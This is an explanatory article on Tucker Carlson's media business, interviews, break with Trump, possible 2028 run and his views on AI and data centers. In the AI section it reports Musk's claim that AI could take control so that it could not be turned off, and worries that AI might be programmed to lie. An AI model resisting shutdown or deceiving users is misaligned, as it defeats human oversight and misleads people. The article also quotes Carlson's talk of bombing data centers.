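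TCN earns most of its money from subscriptions and some from advertising. Carlson and Patel also own part of ALP, a brand of nicotine pouches launched in late 2024 as a joint venture with Turning Point Brands, a maker of smoking accessories. Carlson had previously promoted Zyn, a rival brand owned by Philip Morris International, but fell out with the company over its employees' political donations. Turning Point Brands' share price rose by nearly 30 percent in the seven months after it announced ALP. The company also sells other products, so the rise is only a rough sign of how well the pouches were doing.

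TCN is privately owned and has not disclosed its revenue or subscriber numbers. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the company became profitable sooner than its founders expected, but gave no figures.

Carlson's YouTube channel had more than 5 million followers in April 2026, according to Political Wire's *Is Tucker Carlson Eyeing a Presidential Run* (2026). An episode from that spring, "The Secret History of Biblical Giants", had 1.5 million YouTube views by July. These numbers are not enough to determine whether his audience is larger or smaller than it was at Fox, because many people watch or listen on other platforms and a YouTube view can last less than a minute.

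### The claim to have no investors

Carlson and Patel bought out all of TCN's investors, who made a profit, in a deal that Axios reported in June 2025. In July 2026, Carlson told Columbia Journalism Review, "I don't have an employer. I don't have investors," and added that he had no creditors either.

The terms of the 1789 Capital deal made the buyout easier. The firm held a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity") rather than shares. A SAFE turns an investor's cash into shares if the company later raises more money at an agreed valuation. TCN was profitable and did not need another round, so the founders could pay the investors off instead.

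Carlson's explanation at the time was less accurate. His company had taken about $15 million and was built with it, but he told Axios, "It's hard to claim you're independent when other people own your company," and added, "so we decided not to take investments or loans of any kind." The buyout still mattered politically, because Donald Trump Jr. had joined 1789 Capital as a partner in November 2024, and by the time Carlson turned against the president, the firm no longer had a claim on his company.

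### From a scripted hour to long interviews

Carlson's programme at Fox had to fit an hour with commercial breaks. In May 2024 he launched *The Tucker Carlson Show*, a video and audio podcast with no fixed length. Most episodes are a conversation with one guest, and many still open with a monologue. He no longer writes the monologue down, and told Columbia Journalism Review that he sketches it in his head during a daily sauna.

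He also said he decides everything the show airs, usually without consulting anybody, and that he has "no real idea who watches". He has never listened to a podcast, and he gets almost all his information from text messages and phone calls. He conceded that this information "could be every bit as wrong" as what other people read.

Reddy (2026), in *Tucker Carlson was my favorite anchor. What happened to him?*, complained that Carlson uses his freedom from editors and standards desks to be louder instead of more careful. But Fox's editors had not restrained him much on immigration or the Capitol attack. Carlson says the subject he avoided there was Israel. He turned down stories his staff brought him about it, which he now says was "probably cowardice". He says this changed in early 2025, when Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, visited Trump soon after the inauguration. But the change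 began earlier, since he interviewed a pastor from Bethlehem about Israel's treatment of Christians in April 2024.

### Four interviews

In February 2024 Carlson became the first Western journalist to interview Vladimir Putin since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine two years earlier. They talked in Moscow for about two hours. When Carlson asked why he had invaded, Putin spent nearly half an hour on Russian history, starting in the ninth century. Carlson told viewers that he had first thought this was a filibuster but then decided Putin was sincere.

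Critics said Carlson let Putin justify the war almost unopposed and never asked about Russian war crimes or Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, who died in prison eight days after the interview appeared. Carlson replied at a conference in Dubai that other American outlets already covered those subjects, and that "every leader kills people". Putin said afterwards he had expected sharper questions. Carlson called Navalny's death "barbaric and awful".

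Carlson did press Putin on one matter, the release of Evan Gershkovich, a Wall Street Journal reporter held in Russia. Putin hinted that in return he wanted a Russian imprisoned in Germany for murder. Six months later, both men were freed in the same prisoner exchange. The interview therefore had some news value, although the critics were right about the questions Carlson left out.

In early September 2024, Carlson interviewed Darryl Cooper, who makes the history podcast *Martyr Made*, and introduced him as perhaps the best and most honest popular historian in the United States. Cooper called Winston Churchill the chief villain of the Second World War. He also said that Germany had invaded the east without a plan for its millions of prisoners, and that they "ended up dead" in camps.

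Historians objected that Cooper's account presented a policy of killing as an accident of bad planning. German officials had drawn up plans to starve millions of people before the invasion of the Soviet Union. The Biden White House called the interview an insult to Americans and to the victims of Nazism. Carlson replied that the administration had used a "Churchill myth" to bring the country closer to nuclear war. His reply concerned American policy in Ukraine and did not address what Cooper had said about the prisoners.

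In June 2025, during the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran, Carlson interviewed Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas who wanted the Iranian government overthrown. He asked Cruz how many people lived in Iran. Cruz did not know, and said he didn't sit around memorizing population tables. "You're a senator who's calling for the overthrow of the government," Carlson shouted, and he accused Cruz of knowing nothing about the country.

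Cruz complained that Carlson was obsessed with Israel, and Carlson accused him of hinting at antisemitism. By November Cruz was openly accusing Carlson of antisemitism, which Carlson denies. Axios' *Ted Cruz sets stage for 2028 run with Tucker jabs* (2025) described the feud as groundwork for a presidential campaign. Carlson told Columbia Journalism Review that he had wanted Cruz to feel shame about his ignorance, "and he felt no shame". It is fair to ask someone who wants to change Iran's government how many people live there, though knowing the number would not have made Cruz's policy any better or worse.

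The most damaging of the four interviews, on October 27, 2025, was with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist livestreamer who has praised Hitler. Fuentes told Carlson that "organized Jewry" was an obstacle to keeping the country together, and that he admired Stalin. Carlson said he did not believe in blaming people for their ancestry, but he did not challenge most of this. He was harsher about Christian Zionists, who support Israel for religious reasons. He said they had a "brain virus" and that he disliked them more than anybody.

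Republicans split over Carlson's interview with Fuentes. Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, defended Carlson and then had to apologise to his own staff. Trump said that nobody could tell Carlson whom to interview. Carlson told critics that they were not his editor and should do their own interview with Fuentes. He later expressed some regret to The New York Times, at least about the trouble the interview had caused him, but he called the reporter's repeated questions about Fuentes a "diversion tactic".

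Carlson had pressed Cruz hard four months earlier, but he chose not to press Fuentes. An interviewer can reasonably let an extremist talk so that the audience sees what he believes, but the wish to let guests speak cannot by itself explain why Carlson treated the two men differently.

### The break with Trump

Carlson backed Trump in 2024 and spoke at that year's Republican convention. He says he argued against attacking Iran in about fifty conversations with Trump over ten years, and visited the White House three times in the month before the Twelve-Day War. As late as January 9, 2026, he sat in on a White House meeting between Trump and oil executives.

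Early in 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, this time, as Carlson saw it, to replace its government. He says he "couldn't stop Trump from attacking Iran" and has not spoken to him since. On April 20 he apologised for having supported Trump. In July he described Trump as "enslaved" and not in charge of his own life, and said that Rupert Murdoch had phoned Trump three or four times a day to urge an attack. Carlson says Trump told him about the calls privately, so readers have only Carlson's word for them.

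He left the Republican Party in June and said he would not vote for its candidates in November. On July 1 he announced he would help build a third party. He argued that the two existing parties agree about war and finance, so a person could vote for Trump and "still wind up in a regime-change war".

On August 5 he presented ten principles for the country in a livestream. Most are adjectives, such as fair, sovereign, beautiful and decent, and each comes with demands. Carlson wanted most classified records opened, including those on the Kennedy assassination and the September 11 attacks. He wanted the United States to pay restitution for killing noncombatants and to halt immigration until the effects of AI were clearer. According to Axios' *Tucker Carlson unveils 10-point manifesto amid third-party speculation* (2026), he did not launch a party but called the list a foundation for "whatever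 comes next".

The weekend before, he had hosted a group of Trump's critics on the right at his home in Maine. His allies include the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, Representative Thomas Massie and Joe Kent, who had resigned as Trump's counterterrorism chief over the war. The White House called them an "embarrassing collection of mostly whiny turncoats". Their support among voters is hard to judge. In a New York Times/Siena poll of Republicans and Trump voters, nearly 60 percent of those with a very favourable view of Carlson wanted the next nominee to take the party in a new direction, but that does not mean they would vote for another party.

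### Reports of a 2028 campaign

Carlson himself has said that he does not want to run for president. In June 2026 he told the broadcaster Alex Jones that "of course" he did not want to, although Leeman (2026), in *Tucker Carlson Reveals 2028 Plans After Ditching Republicans*, noted that he left open playing some other part in the election. In July he said, "I don't want to be a candidate." Kent said in August that he and others had urged Carlson to run, and that Carlson had been "pretty public" about refusing.

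The late-November reports of a Carlson presidential campaign go back to one article, *Tucker Carlson prepares to run against 'neocon' Rubio* (Crilly, 2026), which the Washington Examiner published on November 24. Its key sentences, as quoted in *Patrick Bet-David Predicts Tucker Will Make AOC President* (Leeman, 2026), are narrower than the headline. The Examiner "hears that Carlson is preparing a third-party run if Rubio clinched the nomination", and Carlson would stay out if the nominee were his friend JD Vance, the vice president. Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, has long favoured an assertive foreign policy. The claim about Carlson's plans has no named source.

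Carlson's on-the-record comments that week were about the two possible candidates, Marco Rubio and JD Vance. *If Marco Rubio Beats Out JD Vance in 2028* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him telling the activist Brandon Straka that anyone who thought Rubio better for the country than Vance was a "neocon", and calling Rubio a lifelong one.

The condition in the Examiner's report is plausible. Curt Mills, who runs The American Conservative magazine, had already predicted in August that Carlson would not run against Vance and would probably run only if Trump endorsed Rubio, according to the Washington Examiner's *Could Tucker Carlson run in 2028?*. But that plan fits badly with Carlson's case for a third party. Vance was vice president throughout the war that led Carlson to leave the Republican Party, and in April Carlson's biographer, Jason Zengerle, had expected him to blame both Vance and Rubio for it.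 Carlson replied to Straka that Vance has faults, "but compared to what", which is the kind of choice between two evils that he had said a new party should end.

The talk of a campaign may also be a way of helping Vance. Reason's *Will Tucker Carlson run for president?* (2026) raised that suspicion in August. If Republicans believe that nominating Rubio would split their vote, they have a reason to prefer Vance, even if Carlson never runs. Patrick Bet-David, a podcaster who opposes a Carlson run, made the threat sound real by predicting that Carlson would take a few percent of the vote and hand the presidency to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat. It is still hard to tell whether Carlson is serious or bluffing.

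On December 4, 2026, Carlson spent nine minutes attacking Rubio for his mild response to Israeli settlers who had set fire to churches in the West Bank, and said that after such an answer Rubio "can't" run for president. Leeman (2026), in *‘This Is Disgusting!’ Tucker Carlson Declares Marco Rubio ‘Can’t’ Run for President*, reported no announcement of a Carlson campaign. As of December 5, Carlson's opposition to Rubio and preference for Vance are confirmed, but his own candidacy is not. Neither Rubio nor Vance has entered the race.

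## How automation and AI entered his commentary, 2018 to 2026

Carlson's first worry about intelligent machines, in 2018, was that they would put truck drivers out of work. He has since also objected that the people who control AI will be able to manipulate and watch everyone else, that AI could destroy or enslave humanity, and that people will look to it as a god and lose their own purpose.

| Objection | Dates of his main statements |
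|---|---|
| Work | 2018; September 2025; May to October 2026 |
| Surveillance and concentrated power | April 2023; September 2025; May and October 2026 |
| Human extinction | April 2023; April 2024 |
| Religion and human purpose | April 2024; September 2025; October 2026 |

### Driverless trucks

In 2018 Ben Shapiro, a conservative podcaster who had read *Ship of Fools*, asked Carlson whether he would restrict self-driving trucks just to preserve trucking jobs. "Are you joking? In a second," Carlson said, in an exchange Savage quotes in *AI propaganda strikes again*. He said that if he were president, he would tell the Department of Transportation, "We're not letting driverless trucks on the road, period." His reason was that driving was the most common job for American men with only a high school education.

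He gave a longer version that winter in *Just like a FOX*, an interview by Finney in a magazine for trucking executives. He said that farming and manufacturing had already lost most of their jobs for men, and that men who fail at work don't marry, so families fall apart. If autonomous vehicles replaced every truck driver tomorrow, he said, society "would collapse outside the cities in a lot of places". According to the North State Journal, he also complained that the Obama administration had spent almost half a billion dollars on self-driving research, and he called the coming job losses "a social disaster waiting to happen".

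Savage, drawing on the technology writer Cory Doctorow, objects that the federal count of truck drivers includes people who drive delivery vans. Software cannot easily replace them, because someone still has to carry parcels to the door. This does not refute Carlson's claim about the most common job, since he said "driving for a living", which covers delivery, but it means driverless trucks could put fewer men out of work than the federal count suggests. From the free-market side, the Manhattan Institute's *Autonomous Trucking and the Truckers* replied that automated long-haul trucking might have social benefits too.

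Savage also faults Carlson for ignoring how insecure and badly paid trucking already was. Carlson did devote an episode to the industry's conditions on June 1, 2026, with a third-generation trucker as his guest. The full title of that episode, The Tucker Carlson Show's *Ex-Trucker* (2026), still included the phrase "Attempt to Replace You With Machines", but much of the conversation was about deregulation and foreign drivers. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Carlson said it was inevitable that regulators would try to replace American truckers with foreigners.

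### Elon Musk's warning

The radio station WFLA (2023) noted that the Shapiro clip was circulating again on right-wing Twitter in early April 2023. Carlson recorded his interview with Elon Musk on April 13, and Fox broadcast the first of two parts on April 17, a week before dismissing Carlson.

Musk said that AI was more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or cars because it had "the potential of civilizational destruction". He said the probability might be small but was "not trivial". When Carlson asked whether AI could take control and reach a point "where you couldn't turn it off", Musk answered, "Yeah, absolutely", in a clip from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization*. According to the Washington Examiner, he added that this was "definitely where things are headed". This prediction is much bolder than his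 claim of a small chance of disaster, and Carlson did not ask him to reconcile the two.

Musk wanted the government to regulate AI. He also planned a chatbot called TruthGPT to compete with ChatGPT, whose makers he accused of training it "to be politically correct". He thought an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. But a machine could find people interesting without caring what happens to them. Musk also had a commercial interest. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reports that he had registered an AI company in Nevada on March 9.

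Carlson gave his view that Monday morning on *Fox & Friends*. He compared AI's danger to that of nuclear weapons, but said the "deeper problem" was that AI "will control our understanding of reality" and that its makers could program it "to lie to us for political effect". Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quotes him calling this an "attack on democracy". He was already telling viewers that a ruling class deceived them, and he now presented AI as a new way for it to do so.

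### Joe Rogan and the data centers

Carlson made his most extreme statement about AI on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast on April 19, 2024. Rogan compared biological life to a caterpillar that makes a cocoon without knowing why, and said a new digital form of life will come out of it. He thought that at some point AI "essentially becomes a god".

Carlson replied that a machine with more brain power than people is still something people made. He agreed that many would worship it. But he said that if it was going to become the threat to human life that Rogan described, people had "a moral obligation to murder it immediately" and shouldn't feel bad about it, since it was not alive. "If it's bad for people, we should strangle it in its crib," he said, as quoted in the All Israel News article *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns*. He asked why nobody blew up the data centers,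 the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson Completely Dismisses Darwin’s Theory of Evolution, Citing ‘No Evidence’* quotes him going further. "Maybe a good use of nuclear weapons would be to hit the data centers," he said. When Rogan laughed, Carlson replied, "No, I'm serious," and asked, "Why is that crazy?"

Rogan answered that it wasn't crazy "if you think that human beings are the end of this evolutionary chain". He did not dispute that AI might replace humanity, but argued that this would not matter much in the larger scheme of things, since only humans think humans are important. Carlson responded by denying evolution. He falsely claimed there was "no evidence at all" that people descend from single-celled life, and said that God had created people and animals separately. He could have replied instead that evolution explains how species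 arise but gives no one a reason to welcome a successor.

Carlson's argument about extinction in this exchange depends heavily on his religion. In his view, people have a special place in creation, so no machine can be a worthy heir. The argument also supports stopping a technology only if it will exterminate or enslave people, and Carlson relied on Rogan's prediction that AI will. Even someone who accepted that prediction would have good reason to switch the computers off rather than attack them with weapons that kill everyone nearby.

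Carlson also said that day that AI would use a great deal of electricity and that environmentalists were oddly quiet about it (Biles, 2024, *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI*). Two years later, AI's electricity use became one of his main subjects.

### Sam Altman and ChatGPT's moral rules

On September 10, 2025, Carlson released an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Carlson asked what moral framework the company had given ChatGPT and who had chosen it. He said that the world's literature is at war with itself and that the Marquis de Sade has nothing in common with the Gospel of John, so somebody must have chosen between them.

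Altman said that a model first learns from the collective writing of humanity, and that OpenAI then trains it to follow the model spec, a public document that lists what the model should and should not do. He said the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers. He would not name the employees who wrote the rules, but said, "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me," since he or the board could overrule them.

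Altman also said ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. Carlson pointed out that humanity's views are far from middle America's, and asked whether Altman would accept an AI that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do. Altman said users should be free to hold that view without the AI telling them they were immoral. This avoids part of the question, because a chatbot still has to answer when a user asks what is right, and an average of contradictory views gives it no answer.

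Carlson got a fuller answer when he asked about assisted suicide. Altman first said ChatGPT's position was that suicide is bad. After several questions, he said he could imagine it telling a terminally ill adult about assisted dying where the law allows it, though it should not advocate it. He admitted he was "thinking on the spot". *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025) focused on how heavily such decisions weighed on Altman. Altman said he lost most sleep over small choices about the model's behaviour, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it.

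Near the end, Carlson told Altman that AI was "very clearly a religion", because people assume it is more powerful than they are and look to it for guidance. He said religions at least publish a catechism, whereas ChatGPT guides people "in a kind of stealthy way". Altman replied that OpenAI wrote its model spec to serve as that kind of public statement. This fairly answers the charge of secrecy, though a list of rules does not explain why OpenAI chose them.

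Many AI researchers worry that a system may pursue goals nobody intended, even if its makers are honest and publish every rule. Carlson mostly fears what the makers and governments intend, and when he talks about extinction, he does not explain how a machine would come to pursue it.

Carlson also asked Altman about power and privacy. Altman said he used to worry that AI would concentrate power in a few hands, but now expected it to make billions of people more capable. He conceded that the government could demand users' conversations from OpenAI, and said he wanted a law to protect them like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Carlson asked whether he was comfortable with the technology helping to kill people. Altman said OpenAI would not build attack drones. He suspected that many people in the military were asking ChatGPT for advice, and said he did not know "exactly how to feel about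 that".

### Suchir Balaji's death

In the same interview Carlson asked about Suchir Balaji, a 26-year-old former OpenAI programmer who had accused the company of violating copyright law. San Francisco police found him dead in his apartment on November 26, 2024, about a month after The New York Times published his accusations. Carlson had interviewed Balaji's mother in January 2025.

Carlson told Altman that Balaji "was definitely murdered." He cited signs of a struggle, cut camera wires, blood in two rooms, a recent takeout order and the lack of a note. When he said Balaji's mother blamed Altman, Altman said it sounded like an accusation, and Carlson denied making one. Altman said that the death had looked suspicious to him too at first, but that a second report, which described the bullet's path, persuaded him that Balaji had killed himself.

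The official investigation had reached the same conclusion seven months before the interview. According to *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025), the police and the medical examiner found that the only door was deadbolted, that nobody could easily have entered through the windows, and that Balaji's body had no bruises or other signs of a fight. The gun was his own, and examiners found gunshot residue on both his hands. His parents reject the ruling and commissioned two private forensic reports, which they say raise doubts about the blood spatter, among other things.

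Carlson was entitled to put the family's questions to Altman. But his claim of "signs of a struggle" conflicts with the examiner's findings, he did not address the locked door, and people do kill themselves without leaving a note. He was also wrong to say that the city had refused to look beyond its first verdict. No official finding points to Altman or to any killer.

### Kevin O'Leary's data center

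On May 14, 2026, Carlson debated Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*, about a $100 billion data center that O'Leary planned for Box Elder County, Utah. They argued over its electricity, its jobs, its possible use for surveillance, and competition with China. County commissioners had voted unanimously the week before to advance the project, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Shark Tank’s Kevin O’Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data*, described as the cause of a residents' revolt.

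The project became notorious for the claim that it could use more electricity than all of Utah, and the claim is correct. At full size the campus could use 9 gigawatts, while the state uses about 4 on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center in Utah will generate and consume more than*. But the campus would generate its own power from natural gas, off the public grid, so it would not take electricity from Utah's homes. It would still burn an enormous amount of gas.

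Supporters of the data center promised 2,000 jobs, according to Axios' *3 things to know about Utah's massive proposed data center* (2026). That is a lot for a county of just under 60,000 people, but very few for the money, at about $50 million of investment per job. It also does not answer Carlson's larger complaint that AI might eliminate jobs elsewhere. On his show the following week, he said that nobody had made a "real effort to explain" how AI would be great for ordinary people, and that its developers were promising "a slave state run by machines".

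That week Carlson also accused Trump of encouraging data centers in order to spy on Americans. The state body that approved the Utah project exists to develop land around military installations, and the Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* lists "mission-critical defense operations" among the project's uses. Computers used by the military can also be used for surveillance, but none of this is evidence of a plan to watch citizens.

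In the project's announcement, published by Utah Business (2026), O'Leary had argued that China was adding power and data centers "at an unprecedented pace" and that "We can't be idle." This is a reason for the United States to build data centers somewhere, but it does not settle whether Box Elder County should have one of this size or who should bear the costs. O'Leary later weakened his case by claiming on Fox Business that the Chinese government was fuelling the protests. Fox apologised on air and said there was "no evidence" for the claim.

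Residents worried most about water. Many paid a $15 fee to object to the transfer of 1,900 acre-feet, about 620 million gallons, from a ranch to the project, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). Harris (2026) reported in *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center* that O'Leary agreed in early June to give up 20,000 of the 40,000 acres, after demands from the president of the state senate. Despite the smaller site, the design in Dezeen's *First images of Gensler-designed 60-building data centre development in Utah revealed* still has 60 data centers and 7.5 gigawatts, nearly twice Utah's average use. Three lawsuits followed, but KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reported that the plans were quietly moving forward.

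### The split on the right

Other right-wing media figures also worried about AI. Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* collected statements from May and June 2026. Megyn Kelly, Carlson's former Fox colleague, feared for her children's livelihoods, and the podcaster Candace Owens urged people to "cause an uproar" over data centers near them. Matt Walsh, who works at Shapiro's company, The Daily Wire, asked what good it would do to beat China if the result was mass unemployment and constant surveillance.

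Shapiro himself took the other side, as he had over trucks, arguing that AI would lower prices and that almonds use more water than data centers. Glenn Beck, another former Fox host, asked opponents how they would feel if their grandchildren lived under an all-powerful Chinese AI. But Beck had also signed an open letter calling for limits on AI, so supporting data centers does not always mean opposing regulation.

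The Trump administration was divided too. Trump has defended data centers, and he put off signing an order on AI because he feared it would make the country less competitive. He signed it on June 2. The order asks companies to let the government examine new models for cybersecurity risks before release. More than 60 of his allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had wanted the government to test and approve models. Carlson's disagreement with Trump is more fundamental, because he thinks the government will use AI to watch him, and government approval of models wouldn't address that.

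### AI as a reason to end immigration

In July 2026 Carlson connected AI to immigration, his oldest subject at Fox. He argued that immigration should end because AI will destroy jobs and the country will soon need fewer workers. In his ten principles that August, he called for only a temporary halt.

The claim that half of white-collar jobs are going away is a forecast, and nothing close to it had happened by December 2026. If companies had replaced office workers on that scale, the savings should have raised their profits, but the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said in May that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" of AI lifting the profit margins of large American companies. Altman, who has an interest in promoting AI, gave Carlson a more mixed forecast in 2025. He was confident that many customer support workers would lose their jobs and that nurses would be largely safe, but he was unsure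 about programmers. He expected a lot of change in a short time, but less total turnover than people think.

AI has improved very quickly since then, so its small effect so far is weak evidence about the next ten years. Carlson's conclusion has another problem. If AI takes office jobs first, halting immigration would do little to help those workers in places where immigrants mostly drive, build or pick crops. It would also leave companies free to install the machines, which Carlson had wanted to ban in 2018.

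### "Your consent won't be necessary"

In a monologue on October 30, 2026, Carlson compared data centers to a prison whose inmates have to pay for it (Kaloi, 2026, *Tucker Carlson Goes on Wild Rant Against Data Centers*). He said the money would go to billionaires, while everyone else would lose their jobs and "any human autonomy" and could hope for a government check at best. "How about I overthrow the government now?" he asked. He finished by saying that "your consent won't be necessary" once AI and surveillance cameras are powerful enough.

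Carlson's opening claim, that nobody even pretends data centers will improve people's lives, is wrong. Utah's government and O'Leary had spent months promising jobs, growth and security. His remark about the check is a more serious argument, because it would apply even if AI made the country rich. He said that paying people to do nothing destroys them, whether the money comes from welfare or a billion-dollar inheritance. He offered no evidence beyond "We see the results." Carlson often says that people can find purpose in family, study or worship, which is a reason to doubt that they need a paid job to avoid being destroyed.

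His complaint about consent has some basis in Box Elder County, where three elected commissioners could advance a project of this size over loud objections. But residents had some influence, since their protests helped halve the site.
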